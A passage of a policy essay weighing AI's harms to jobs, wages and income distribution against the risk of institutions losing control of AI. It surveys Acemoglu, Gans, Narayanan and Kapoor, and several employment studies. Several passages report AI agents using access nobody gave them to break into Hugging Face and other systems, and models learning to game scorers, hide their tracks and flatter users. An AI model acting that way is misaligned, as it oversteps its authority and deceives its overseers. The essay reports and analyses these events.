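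Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if AI is a normal technology, other risks become "far more important" than catastrophic ones. Their list includes inequality, mass job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, concentrated power, a declining press and democratic backsliding. All of these come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, much as factory owners used machinery in the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's survival, but consider them extremely serious. The order of priority matters because remedies for catastrophic risks can conflict with remedies for the others. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies might help contain a dangerous system, but would give those companies still more power.

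This ranking puts active loss of control near the bottom, but not the minister's problem, because an agency that no longer answers to Parliament is more like democratic backsliding than like a runaway machine. Someone could accept every premise of the essay and still think passive loss of control deserves as much attention as wages.

Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology, attacks the essay from the opposite direction to most critics. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) rejects predictions that AI will destroy humanity, but objects that "normal" makes the technology sound like the next step in inevitable progress. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America. The charge of inevitability is a little unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology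 determines its own future. But Noble's history raises a difficulty for them, because they rely on public institutions to restrain companies, and those institutions may share the companies' interests.

### The reassessment after the incidents

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan revised parts of their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They said they had concentrated on AI in widespread use and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They had also been too confident, they said, that companies would take basic precautions. They acknowledged underplaying how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

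These are substantial concessions. In 2025 they had argued that a system that took its instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail at minor tasks long before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, using access nobody had given them. An institution that carefully decides how much power to give its own AI can still be harmed by the carelessness of a company it has never dealt with.

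Kapoor and Narayanan think their expectation of gradual change has held up, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and because people reacted fiercely even to fairly small harms. The attack on Hugging Face fits this account well, but the Medicare breach fits it less well because Australians heard about it only months later. The evidence also excludes any incidents that left no trace, since nobody would know of them.

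Kapoor and Narayanan place themselves between AI safety researchers, who mostly saw the incidents as a failure to give models the right aims, and security specialists, who mostly saw negligence. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer firmly in the second group, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident" and that talk of rogue machines lets the company avoid responsibility. Other experts told Derek Johnson, for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), that established security and policy measures can largely control the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents unless companies invest much more in them, and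 they want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer to identify specific risks and defend against each one. In their view, many safety researchers treat any rogue agent as catastrophic on the assumption that it could cause harm in endless ways. Kapoor and Narayanan now consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out without human help, and they also want defences against biological weapons and the risks of military AI.

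They had explained this preference in May in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). There they argued separately about jobs and misuse. Slow adoption delays AI's effects on work, but an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company, so safety depends on whether defenders can keep up. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not the buyer used AI. They argued that restricting the models themselves would gain only a few months, because competitors soon catch up.

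Defending against specific risks works best when people can identify them in advance, but Kapoor and Narayanan were themselves surprised by how fast one of these risks grew. It also works better against attacks than against slow decline. For example, keeping out intruders and screening dangerous purchases would not stop a ministry from gradually losing the ability to check its own decisions.

This approach also requires a lot from government. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and someone has to warn the schools, hospitals and small offices that can't defend themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States is bad at this, after decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to block decisions. They would rather repair ordinary policymaking than bypass it with emergency powers, but their case that institutions can govern AI depends on institutions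 they think need repair.

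## What AI has done to jobs, wages and the distribution of income so far

Narayanan and Kapoor rank mass job losses and inequality above catastrophic risks. Economists have looked for both in payrolls, tax records and surveys since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They largely agree that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but they disagree about whether it has made first jobs harder to get.

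### Total employment

American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and the government revised its figures for August and September up by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). AI seems to have had little effect on the total. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was eliminating about 11,000 US jobs a month on balance, down from 16,000 two months earlier (Lichtenberg, *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, 2026). At that rate, AI would eliminate about 132,000 jobs in a year, fewer than employers added in October alone.

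Layoff announcements look more alarming, but they are weak evidence because employers may not give the real reason for a cut. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) cites counts in which US employers blamed AI for 4,247 job cuts in 2023, 54,836 in 2025, and about a quarter of all the cuts they announced in March 2026. Some employers may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people. Others may understate its role. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon attributed large cuts to a drive against bureaucracy while it was investing heavily in AI.

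Layoff counts also miss the jobs that companies never advertise. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the share of workers in each occupation. Its researchers explained in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. They found that the shares were broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In a later report, which also examined how long people from highly exposed jobs had been unemployed, the lab called anxiety about AI's present effects "largely speculative", according to Fortune. This is good evidence against a general upheaval, but weaker evidence that small groups are unaffected, because an occupation's share of workers can stay the same while employers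 hire fewer beginners and keep more of their older staff.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm concerns beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups, ranked by how susceptible the tasks are to automation by language models.

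Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. So for every 100 young people who worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026. There would have been about 110 if employment in those groups had grown as fast as in the other three, so the shortfall is about 19 per cent (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure it was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

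Firms reduced their employment of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing them. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Where people mostly use it as an aid, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI may replace knowledge people learn from textbooks and manuals more easily than knowledge they gain by practice. On that view, AI at the benefits agency would replace someone who knows the rulebook before someone who has learned on the job that school cleaners earn almost nothing in August.

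*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls these results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also compared occupations that are alike in some other respect.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth of occupations minus least exposed fifth |
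|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Working from home | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Of the three adjustments, the one for education shrinks the gap most. With all three, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The pandemic may have disrupted students' education and hurt graduates' prospects regardless of AI, in which case the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. Or AI may mainly devalue the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

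Some of the decline also began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed, by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, leaving about 17 to explain.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, and that estimate's margin of error includes zero. ADP's sample has a larger share of big firms and manufacturers than the country as a whole. Revisions to the government survey's weights explain part of the discrepancy, but the size of the national effect is still in doubt.

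Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the weaker employment of young graduates. In *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, Tedeschi (2026) notes that employment has also fallen since 2023 among young people without degrees, who are less likely to have jobs exposed to AI. In national survey data, he finds that young graduates' weaker employment is strongly linked to remote work and less strongly to AI. Employers may prefer experienced people for remote jobs, where nobody sits beside a beginner. A New York Fed study made a similar argument about youth unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). In the ADP data, however, adjusting for remote work hardly reduces the gap, so the result depends partly on the dataset.

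Census Bureau researchers have found signs of harm in government records too. Tedeschi summarises a study by Orr, Tucker and Warren of graduates whose college subjects were in the 10 per cent most exposed to AI. After late 2022, their initial employment fell by about 5 percentage points and their initial earnings by about 13 per cent, relative to graduates in less exposed subjects.

But unemployment has not followed the same pattern. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, the months when most of them start looking for work. Their unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change this result.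 The paper's monthly survey includes few people of this age in any one occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect. Young Americans are probably finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, and AI is probably one reason, but the 19 per cent figure probably overstates how much AI has contributed.

### Employers that adopted AI

Most American studies infer AI's effects from people's occupations, but Danish researchers can compare employers that adopted AI with those that did not. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as accounting, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to official records and compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who used chatbots and similar workers who did not.

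The average effect was about zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Fewer young Danes were working in exposed occupations, as in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut young workers' jobs more than others. This weakens the case that AI caused the decline, although a firm might also hire fewer beginners because it expects to use AI later. The work had changed more than pay. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere.

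Those records end in December 2024, before agents came into wide use. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, follows employment until late 2025. The researchers estimated the path each firm's employment was on before 2023, then measured how far the firm departed from it. After two years, firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen about 6 per cent further below their paths than non-adopters. By late 2025, the gap was about 11 per cent.

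All of that gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which had again reduced hiring. Employment in exposed occupations at adopting firms fell about 25 per cent below trend, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations. Wages did not respond. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, since an owner who plans to run a smaller business may adopt AI as part of the same plan. The firms are also too small to affect Denmark's total employment.

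The two Danish studies cover different dates and define adoption differently, so the later one does not refute the earlier. It does suggest that an absence of effects in 2024 is a poor guide to 2026. The same caution applies to a Norwegian study of complete employment records up to March 2025, which found no solid evidence that AI had displaced young workers (AlphaGalileo, *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*).

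### How much employers use AI

AI's effects on the whole economy may be small partly because many employers have only recently begun to use it. Bonin and colleagues identified adopters from Denmark's official survey, in which the share of firms using AI rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2025. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable for them.

Workers often start using AI before their employers promote it. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers and found that, where employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training, about 40 per cent had used a chatbot at work but only about 7 per cent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use and provided both tools and training, 93 per cent had used one and 28 per cent used one daily. In the United States, the share of workers using AI has approached half, according to studies that Brynjolfsson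 and colleagues cite.

Chatbots can already do much of the work of call centres, so AI might be expected to have larger effects there. But the industry association in the Philippines, which handles many calls for companies abroad, has reported continued growth since 2022. Its figures also include other outsourced office work, and it has an interest in reporting growth. Companies in rich countries may also still be moving jobs to the Philippines while needing fewer people overall.

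### How income can move from labour to capital

AI could reduce the share of income that goes to workers even if everyone keeps a job. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's account of how this happens, the most widely used one, treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines perform.

Suppose an economy's total income of 100 is divided equally among 100 tasks. People do 60 of them and machines do 40, so labour receives 60 per cent. AI then takes over 10 of the people's tasks. Labour's share falls to 50 per cent, and if total income stays the same, total wages fall from 60 to 50. Economists call this the displacement effect.

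However, firms automate because machines are cheaper, so output normally rises. If total income grows by 10 per cent, wages come to half of 110, or 55. Higher productivity would have to raise income by 20 per cent to return wages to 60, and labour's share would still be 50 per cent.

New tasks can restore people's share of tasks. If 25 new tasks appear that only people can do, people perform 75 of 125 tasks, or 60 per cent again. Past technologies created many such tasks, and the Danish workers who now check AI output are an early example. But the effect depends on how much new work there is. The benefits agency's 40 reviewers have new tasks, but they replaced most of 2,000 caseworkers.

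Workers fare worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it displaces them and adds almost nothing to output. A company can still find such a machine worth buying.

### Pay, profits and ownership

Income was already shifting away from workers before generative AI. Kandasamy cites figures showing that labour productivity in high-income countries rose by 29 per cent between 1999 and 2024 while real wages rose by 15 per cent. Over roughly the same period, labour's share of income in the United States fell by 4.2 percentage points. Chatbots were available for only the last two of those 25 years, so AI can't have caused most of the shift, though it could speed it up.

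Wage gaps have not clearly widened because of AI either. In the ADP data, base pay has changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations, though base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs. Census researchers found a 13 per cent fall in graduates' initial earnings, which can be consistent with the ADP data because graduates may be entering different occupations. If a computer science graduate takes a job in a shop, the average earnings of computer science graduates fall while programmers' pay stays the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that women are more exposed to AI on average, so a gap between men and women could open later.

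Owners of AI companies have gained enormously, at least on paper. In February 2026, investors in a funding round valued Anthropic at about $380 billion. Such a valuation mostly reflects the profits investors expect, so it is more a forecast of how income will be distributed than a measure of how it is distributed now. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would spread some of the gains but is voluntary.

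### Forecasts

Economists' predictions range much more widely than their measurements. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu estimates how much AI could add over ten years to total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He starts with evidence that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of those within a decade. That leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. If AI reduces their cost by about 14.4 per cent, the gain is

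0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 per cent over the whole decade. Acemoglu expects the effect on inequality to be modest too, though he thinks AI will widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour.

The inputs look too low, because they rest largely on early studies of chatbots and agents can now complete tasks that take a person a week. But even trebling the share of tasks and doubling the saving gives only 0.138 × 0.288, or about 4 per cent over ten years, which would be welcome but not revolutionary. A much larger figure requires assuming that AI takes over most of the economy's work or speeds up the discovery of new technologies, which this calculation leaves out.

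In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh consider the possibility that AI will eventually do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. Automation pushes people into the remaining tasks and lowers their pay, while investment in machines makes those tasks more valuable and raises it. Wages depend on which effect is stronger. If there are always enough harder tasks for people, wages can rise forever. If the tasks run out, wages may grow for years and then collapse as machines get close to doing all of them.

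Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models the long run of such an economy. Machines would take over all the work that growth depends on, though people might keep some other work. The cost of the computing power needed to do a job would set the wage for it, because no employer would pay a person more. As computing power multiplied, labour's share of income would approach zero. Wages need not fall to zero, but output would barely fall if people stopped working, which is the condition feared in the gradual disempowerment argument.

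The shortest timetable comes from the AI industry. Anthropic's Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, as Humlum and Vestergaard note. OpenAI's Altman has since said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has, according to Fairlie and Wu.

These forecasts disagree less directly than they seem to, because Acemoglu predicts the effects of limited AI over one decade, while Korinek, Suh and Restrepo work out what would follow if AI could do everything. The main disputes are about how soon that might happen, how quickly firms would reorganise, and whether some necessary work would always need a person. Employment data up to 2026 count somewhat against the fastest timetables but can't rule out the slower ones, since Korinek and Suh's model allows wages to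 rise for years before collapsing.

The evidence on control also mixes measurements and predictions. Both the shortfall of young workers and the 83 days that OpenAI's notice took to reach Services Australia have already happened. Labour's share approaching zero and a state that no longer needs its people are predictions that rest on similar assumptions about AI. It would be unfair to compare today's employment figures with a forecast of lost control, or today's computer breaches with a forecast of mass unemployment. Employment is also measured better than control. Governments have counted jobs every month for generations, so a large fall in employment would soon show up. No office publishes a monthly count of the ministry decisions that a minister could still discover and correct, so a similar decline in control could go unrecorded.

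## The argument for putting labour and distribution first

Governments can't work on everything at once. Suppose the minister responsible for the benefits agency can afford one new programme this year. She could pay for wage insurance and retraining for the dismissed caseworkers, or for a team that checks whether anyone can still correct the AI agents. The case for putting the workers first is that they have already lost their jobs, while nobody knows whether the agency is beyond correction. The workers have little power to protect themselves, and governments already know how to tax, insure and retrain. Talk of runaway machines also takes up time that officials could spend on the AI companies' profits and market power, and it promotes the companies' products by making them sound impressive.

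Few people hold every part of this argument. Writers on AI ethics made the charge of diversion long before the incidents of 2026. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks stories of rogue machines excuse OpenAI and also make its models seem extremely powerful.

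Alberto Garzón, an economist and former Spanish government minister, frames the argument in terms of ownership. In *Have we lost control over AI?* (Garzón, 2026), he lists job losses, workplace surveillance and dependence on a few American companies among the real dangers. He concludes that a minority has always controlled AI, with everyone else at its mercy, so humanity isn't about to lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor also rank inequality above catastrophe, but mainly because they consider catastrophe speculative.

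Most of the economics in this argument comes from Acemoglu. According to the abstract of his paper *Harms of AI*, reprinted by The Living Library, the technology's harms come from using it to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens, and more competition may not be enough to prevent them. In *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), Acemoglu complained that the debate focused far too much on catastrophes caused by superintelligent machines and neglected more immediate risks, though his position in 2026 is more complicated.

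### Acemoglu's "distorted intelligence"

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published on 28 September 2026, Acemoglu argues that the attack on Hugging Face resulted from the way companies train models and doesn't show that models have become too advanced. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well on some measure, such as users' approval or the share of tasks it completes. No such measure captures everything people want, so a model that pursues one relentlessly may learn to cheat, hide what it has done, flatter users and sound confident when it is wrong.

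Acemoglu suspects a second habit makes this worse. To improve a model at programming or legal work, companies usually adjust the whole model instead of building a separate tool. Each adjustment may overfit the model, teaching it to do well on one measure in a way that distorts its behaviour elsewhere. He admits that models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure. As evidence, he quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. He also cites Anthropic, which attributed its own models' break-ins to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

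Acemoglu compares the models to a car with a powerful engine but faulty steering and brakes, whereas the usual story is about a supercar that wants to take the wheel from its driver. The Norwegian translation, Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor uten å sørge for at bilen kan* (2026), takes its title from this comparison and criticises the engine's builders for neglecting the steering and brakes. In the version published by Social Europe, *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, he wants developers to use simpler measures that are harder to game and to confine models to clearly defined fields.

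Acemoglu accepts that there is a control problem, since people can lose control of a machine whether or not it has aims of its own, as a driver does when the brakes fail. But he describes the problem as a manufacturing fault, and he sees no convincing sign that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. He separates this problem from the question of whose interests AI should serve, pointing out that the leaders of AI companies do not want the same things as American workers or people in developing countries. He calls both matters important and says they need different measures.

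METR's finding that the agents were trying to learn how a scorer worked fits this diagnosis well. Acemoglu also suggests that companies are building a house of cards that will become more likely to collapse as people demand more of it, but this fits less well with agents that now finish tasks lasting a working week. His diagnosis also leaves out passive loss of control, which could happen in a ministry whose agents had excellent brakes if nobody there knew when to use them.

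Acemoglu also thinks AI poses a serious danger to democracy. The Logic reports that at a summit in Toronto in the spring of 2026, he called AI's progress "spell-binding" and warned that artificial general intelligence, if developers achieved it, would mean "goodbye to democracy". In an earlier article, summarised by MIT News, he called AI one of the gravest threats humanity has faced, mainly because it could undermine people's ability to learn, experiment and share knowledge. Anyone who cites him as an authority for ignoring loss of control has to disregard these statements.

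### Whose objectives, and who decides

In early October 2026, Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, answered them. Gans collected the posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026).

Gans agrees that people choose what AI is for. Somebody always sets the objective a model learns from, and the people who rate its answers during training impose their judgment on it. Users usually don't mind, but sometimes they may not notice the bias. Gans mentions the historian Jill Lepore, who lamented that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its models without a public convention, something no democracy has ever done.

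Gans disagrees with Acemoglu about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Acemoglu asks whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence, and Gans replies that a system can have both. A very capable machine pursuing a badly specified goal is the traditional worry of AI safety research, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine told to make paperclips. Gans also opposes confining AI to safe fields. He thinks this would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few organisations. If governments had taken this approach from the start, he argues, most people would never have been able to use AI. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, since people have learned to live with each other's distortions. He acknowledges a personal interest, because such restrictions would probably have stopped his own AI start-up.

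Dealing with problems afterwards works if somebody notices them in time and can still put them right. People's mistakes often meet these conditions, but the Australian government took more than four years to stop Robodebt, and it didn't learn of the Medicare breach until OpenAI told it. Gans's approach is reasonable for a shop's chatbot but much riskier for an agency whose agents all run on one model and decide thousands of claims a day.

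Acemoglu observes that people who expect AI to transform jobs, politics and daily life often also want to leave its direction to experts, and he finds these positions hard to reconcile. He thinks democratic institutions should decide its direction if AI is even half as important as these people say.

Acemoglu sets out the opposing case but finds much of it unconvincing. According to that case, polarisation has damaged democratic decision-making, and AI may be too complex for most citizens to judge. Competition between companies, or between the United States and China, might also push AI in a socially useful direction, and the industry's leaders might be ethical enough to trust. Acemoglu thinks societies can overcome polarisation, and that big decisions sometimes bring them together.

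The objection about complexity is partly right. Voters don't need to understand a neural network to decide whether every refused claimant should have their case heard by a person, but they need experts to tell them whether an agency's AI agents will follow that rule. The argument from competition looks weak after a summer in which competing companies neglected known precautions.

Economist Maximilian Kasy had made Acemoglu's question more specific in *Democratic control of the means of prediction* (2022), a response to one of Acemoglu's lectures. AI uses data to optimise a reward, so Kasy asks who defines the reward, who owns the data and who does the optimising. He wants democratic control of all three. But a parliament can control them only if its decisions change what companies and agencies do. Acemoglu's and Kasy's remedy for AI that serves the wrong people therefore depends on institutions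 that can still be directed by the people they answer to.

### How much proof a lasting harm needs

Acemoglu believes that AI has already destroyed jobs. According to Fortune (2026), about 4 per cent of American layoffs in 2025 were directly related to AI, while payroll records point to a modest and disputed effect on young workers. So the harm to workers that economists can measure is fairly small, and the large harm is still a forecast.

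The evidence on control has a similar gap. AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems, but a severe and lasting loss of control remains a prediction, and Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for it only "weakly plausible". Labour probably comes first if a government compares measured harms, but comparing forecasts gives it no such simple reason to prioritise either.

*Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, accuses Acemoglu of arguing in an earlier article that AI can't be dangerous later because it is dangerous now. That would be a bad argument, but someone can put labour first without denying future dangers, by holding that governments should deal with established harms before possible ones.

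This rule makes sense when a government can wait for better evidence and then act. It makes much less sense when waiting removes the means of acting. Suppose the benefits agency can save 3 units of money this year by dismissing the last hundred caseworkers who decide claims by hand. Within a year it will learn whether it can correct its AI agents, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it can't. In that case it would lose 5 units if the caseworkers were still there to take over, and 50 if they had gone. Dismissing them now therefore adds an expected loss of

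0.1 × (50 − 5) = 4.5 units,

which is more than the 3 units it saves. The agency should keep the caseworkers for the year, even though it will probably turn out not to have needed them. If it could rehire them quickly, so that it lost only 10 units without them, the added loss would be 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 0.5, and it should take the saving.

A harm that is hard to reverse can justify action on weaker evidence. But this reasoning has limits, since anyone can imagine a disaster so large that a tiny chance of it would justify any expense. The case for acting is stronger when there is a plausible mechanism and some early evidence, and when the precaution is cheap. Keeping a hundred caseworkers on staff for a year meets those conditions more easily than halting all AI research would.

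Losing a job can also do lasting harm. In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan reported that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who had lost their jobs at shrinking firms still earned about a quarter less than expected six years later. A young person who can't get a first job may never learn the skills it would have taught. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to act early on both job loss and the loss of control over institutions. It is a reason to put control first only if control of an institution would be harder to recover than a career.

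The victims also differ less than the argument suggests. The jobs most exposed to AI include programming and accounting, which are often well paid, although beginners in them have little bargaining power. When a benefits agency can't correct its mistakes, the first to suffer are its claimants, who are among the poorest people in the country. Robodebt's victims, for example, had even less power than a redundant caseworker with a union.

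### Whether one worry crowds out the other

The charge of diversion is a claim about attention, so researchers can test it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so they could not choose their analysis after seeing the results. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. All then rated how much different risks worried them.

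People who read catastrophic warnings became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. This is evidence against the claim that such warnings distract people. Participants overall were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

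This is strong evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which frightening headlines distract people from job losses. But the participants read only a few headlines, not years of news coverage. They could also rate every risk as highly as they liked, whereas a legislative committee that spends five of its 20 annual hearing days on rogue agents has at most 15 left for everything else. To find out whether legislators neglect labour, researchers would have to follow hearings, bills and budgets over time, and compare legislatures that gave different amounts of attention to catastrophic risk. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether one subject had displaced another or a new scandal had drawn attention to both.

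Campaigners have found it hard to hold the public's attention with warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect the danger with their own lives. People become more concerned when messages are about employment, relationships or mental health. Warnings of extinction that get so little attention are unlikely to draw much of it away from other messages, at least among the public. Legislators may respond differently, since they also hear from experts and company executives.

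Some writers on the left have refused to choose between protecting workers and preventing a loss of control over AI. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), David Futrelle told readers of *The Nation*, an American left-wing magazine, to fear AI and regulate it aggressively. If a law required agencies to keep readable records of their AI agents' decisions, investigators could use the records to detect runaway agents, and unions could use them to challenge unfair dismissals. A legislative committee could consider both concerns in the same hearing.

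### Warnings that flatter the companies

Garzón asks how people who warn that a technology could kill everyone can also have the strongest financial reasons to build it. He notes that AI companies' share prices have soared throughout years of such warnings. In his view, investors also take a warning that AI could destroy humanity as a sign that AI's capacity to make profits has multiplied. He thinks the engineers believe what they say.

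His explanation may be right about investors, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. Investors could believe in the danger and still expect to make money before it arrives. Forecasts about work invite similar suspicion, because a company that predicts the end of office jobs is telling employers that its product can replace their staff. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Russell's Teapot* treats predictions of mass unemployment and of human extinction alike, as claims that AI companies use to keep investors enthralled. Anyone who discounts a forecast because it benefits the company making it should discount both, and look for evidence from people who gain nothing from either.

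Garzón's more fundamental claim is that somebody is always in charge of AI. Like the writer Richard Seymour, whom he cites, he argues that AI can act only through infrastructure, permissions and objectives that people have provided, so the people who deploy it are responsible for what it does. This is a good argument about blame, but people can be responsible for things they can't control, as a dog's owner is when the dog slips its lead and bites a child. Garzón also says that people program all of an AI system's objectives in advance. But OpenAI's staff chose a test and a way of scoring it, none of them chose to attack Hugging Face, and for weeks the company's leaders did not know what their agents were doing.

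If a few owners control AI, the public's problem amounts to capture, and limiting those owners' power would be the right remedy. But taking away their power would leave someone else with the same faulty technology if the owners can't control it either. Events at OpenAI suggest that one company can have both problems.

### Tools that need a working state

The labour argument is most practical in its remedies. Acemoglu and his colleagues David Autor and Simon Johnson propose taxing labour and capital more equally, giving workers more say over technology and enforcing competition law, according to Dhaka Courier. Governments have long experience with such measures. In Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), Garzón defends Acemoglu against The Economist's attack and supports his concern for workers, but finds the proposals vague.

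All these tools depend on a state that can pass laws and make companies obey them. Acemoglu's history of the middle class shows why the state might lose that ability. In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he explained that post-war businesses raised wages because they needed more workers to make more cars and fridges, while democratic governments and unions stopped them from coercing or cheating those workers. If AI removed the need for more workers, institutions would have to protect people without the help that scarce labour used to provide.

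Those who would put control first can therefore reply that redistribution only works while institutions still respond to voters, but this can also be a reason to act early on labour. A government can tax before its power to do so weakens, and people with secure incomes can better afford to go to court, strike or join a campaign when an institution stops responding to them. The two programmes support each other, so the minister may lose more by neglecting either one than by putting them in the wrong order.

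Governments also have familiar tools for keeping institutions under control. Auditors, appeal courts and random checks are at least as old as unemployment insurance, and governments have tried retraining for decades with mixed results. The labour argument does have a real advantage in that success is easier to measure. An official can find out whether caseworkers dismissed last year have jobs now, but it is much harder to show that a new audit team has prevented something that might never have happened anyway.

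### A comparison in numbers

Some people try to settle the order by comparing expected harm. Suppose AI is certain to cause a labour harm of 10 units, and one unit of money would cut it by 5 per cent. Spending that money avoids

10 × 0.05 = 0.5 units of harm.

Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that institutions lose control in a way that would cause a harm of 500. If one unit of money would cut that expected harm by the same proportion, it avoids

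0.02 × 500 × 0.05 = 0.5 units,

exactly as much. A small change in either assumption breaks the tie.

| Chance of losing control | Cut from one unit of money | Expected harm avoided | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.5 | Neither |
| 1% | 5% | 0.25 | Labour |
| 4% | 5% | 1.0 | Control |
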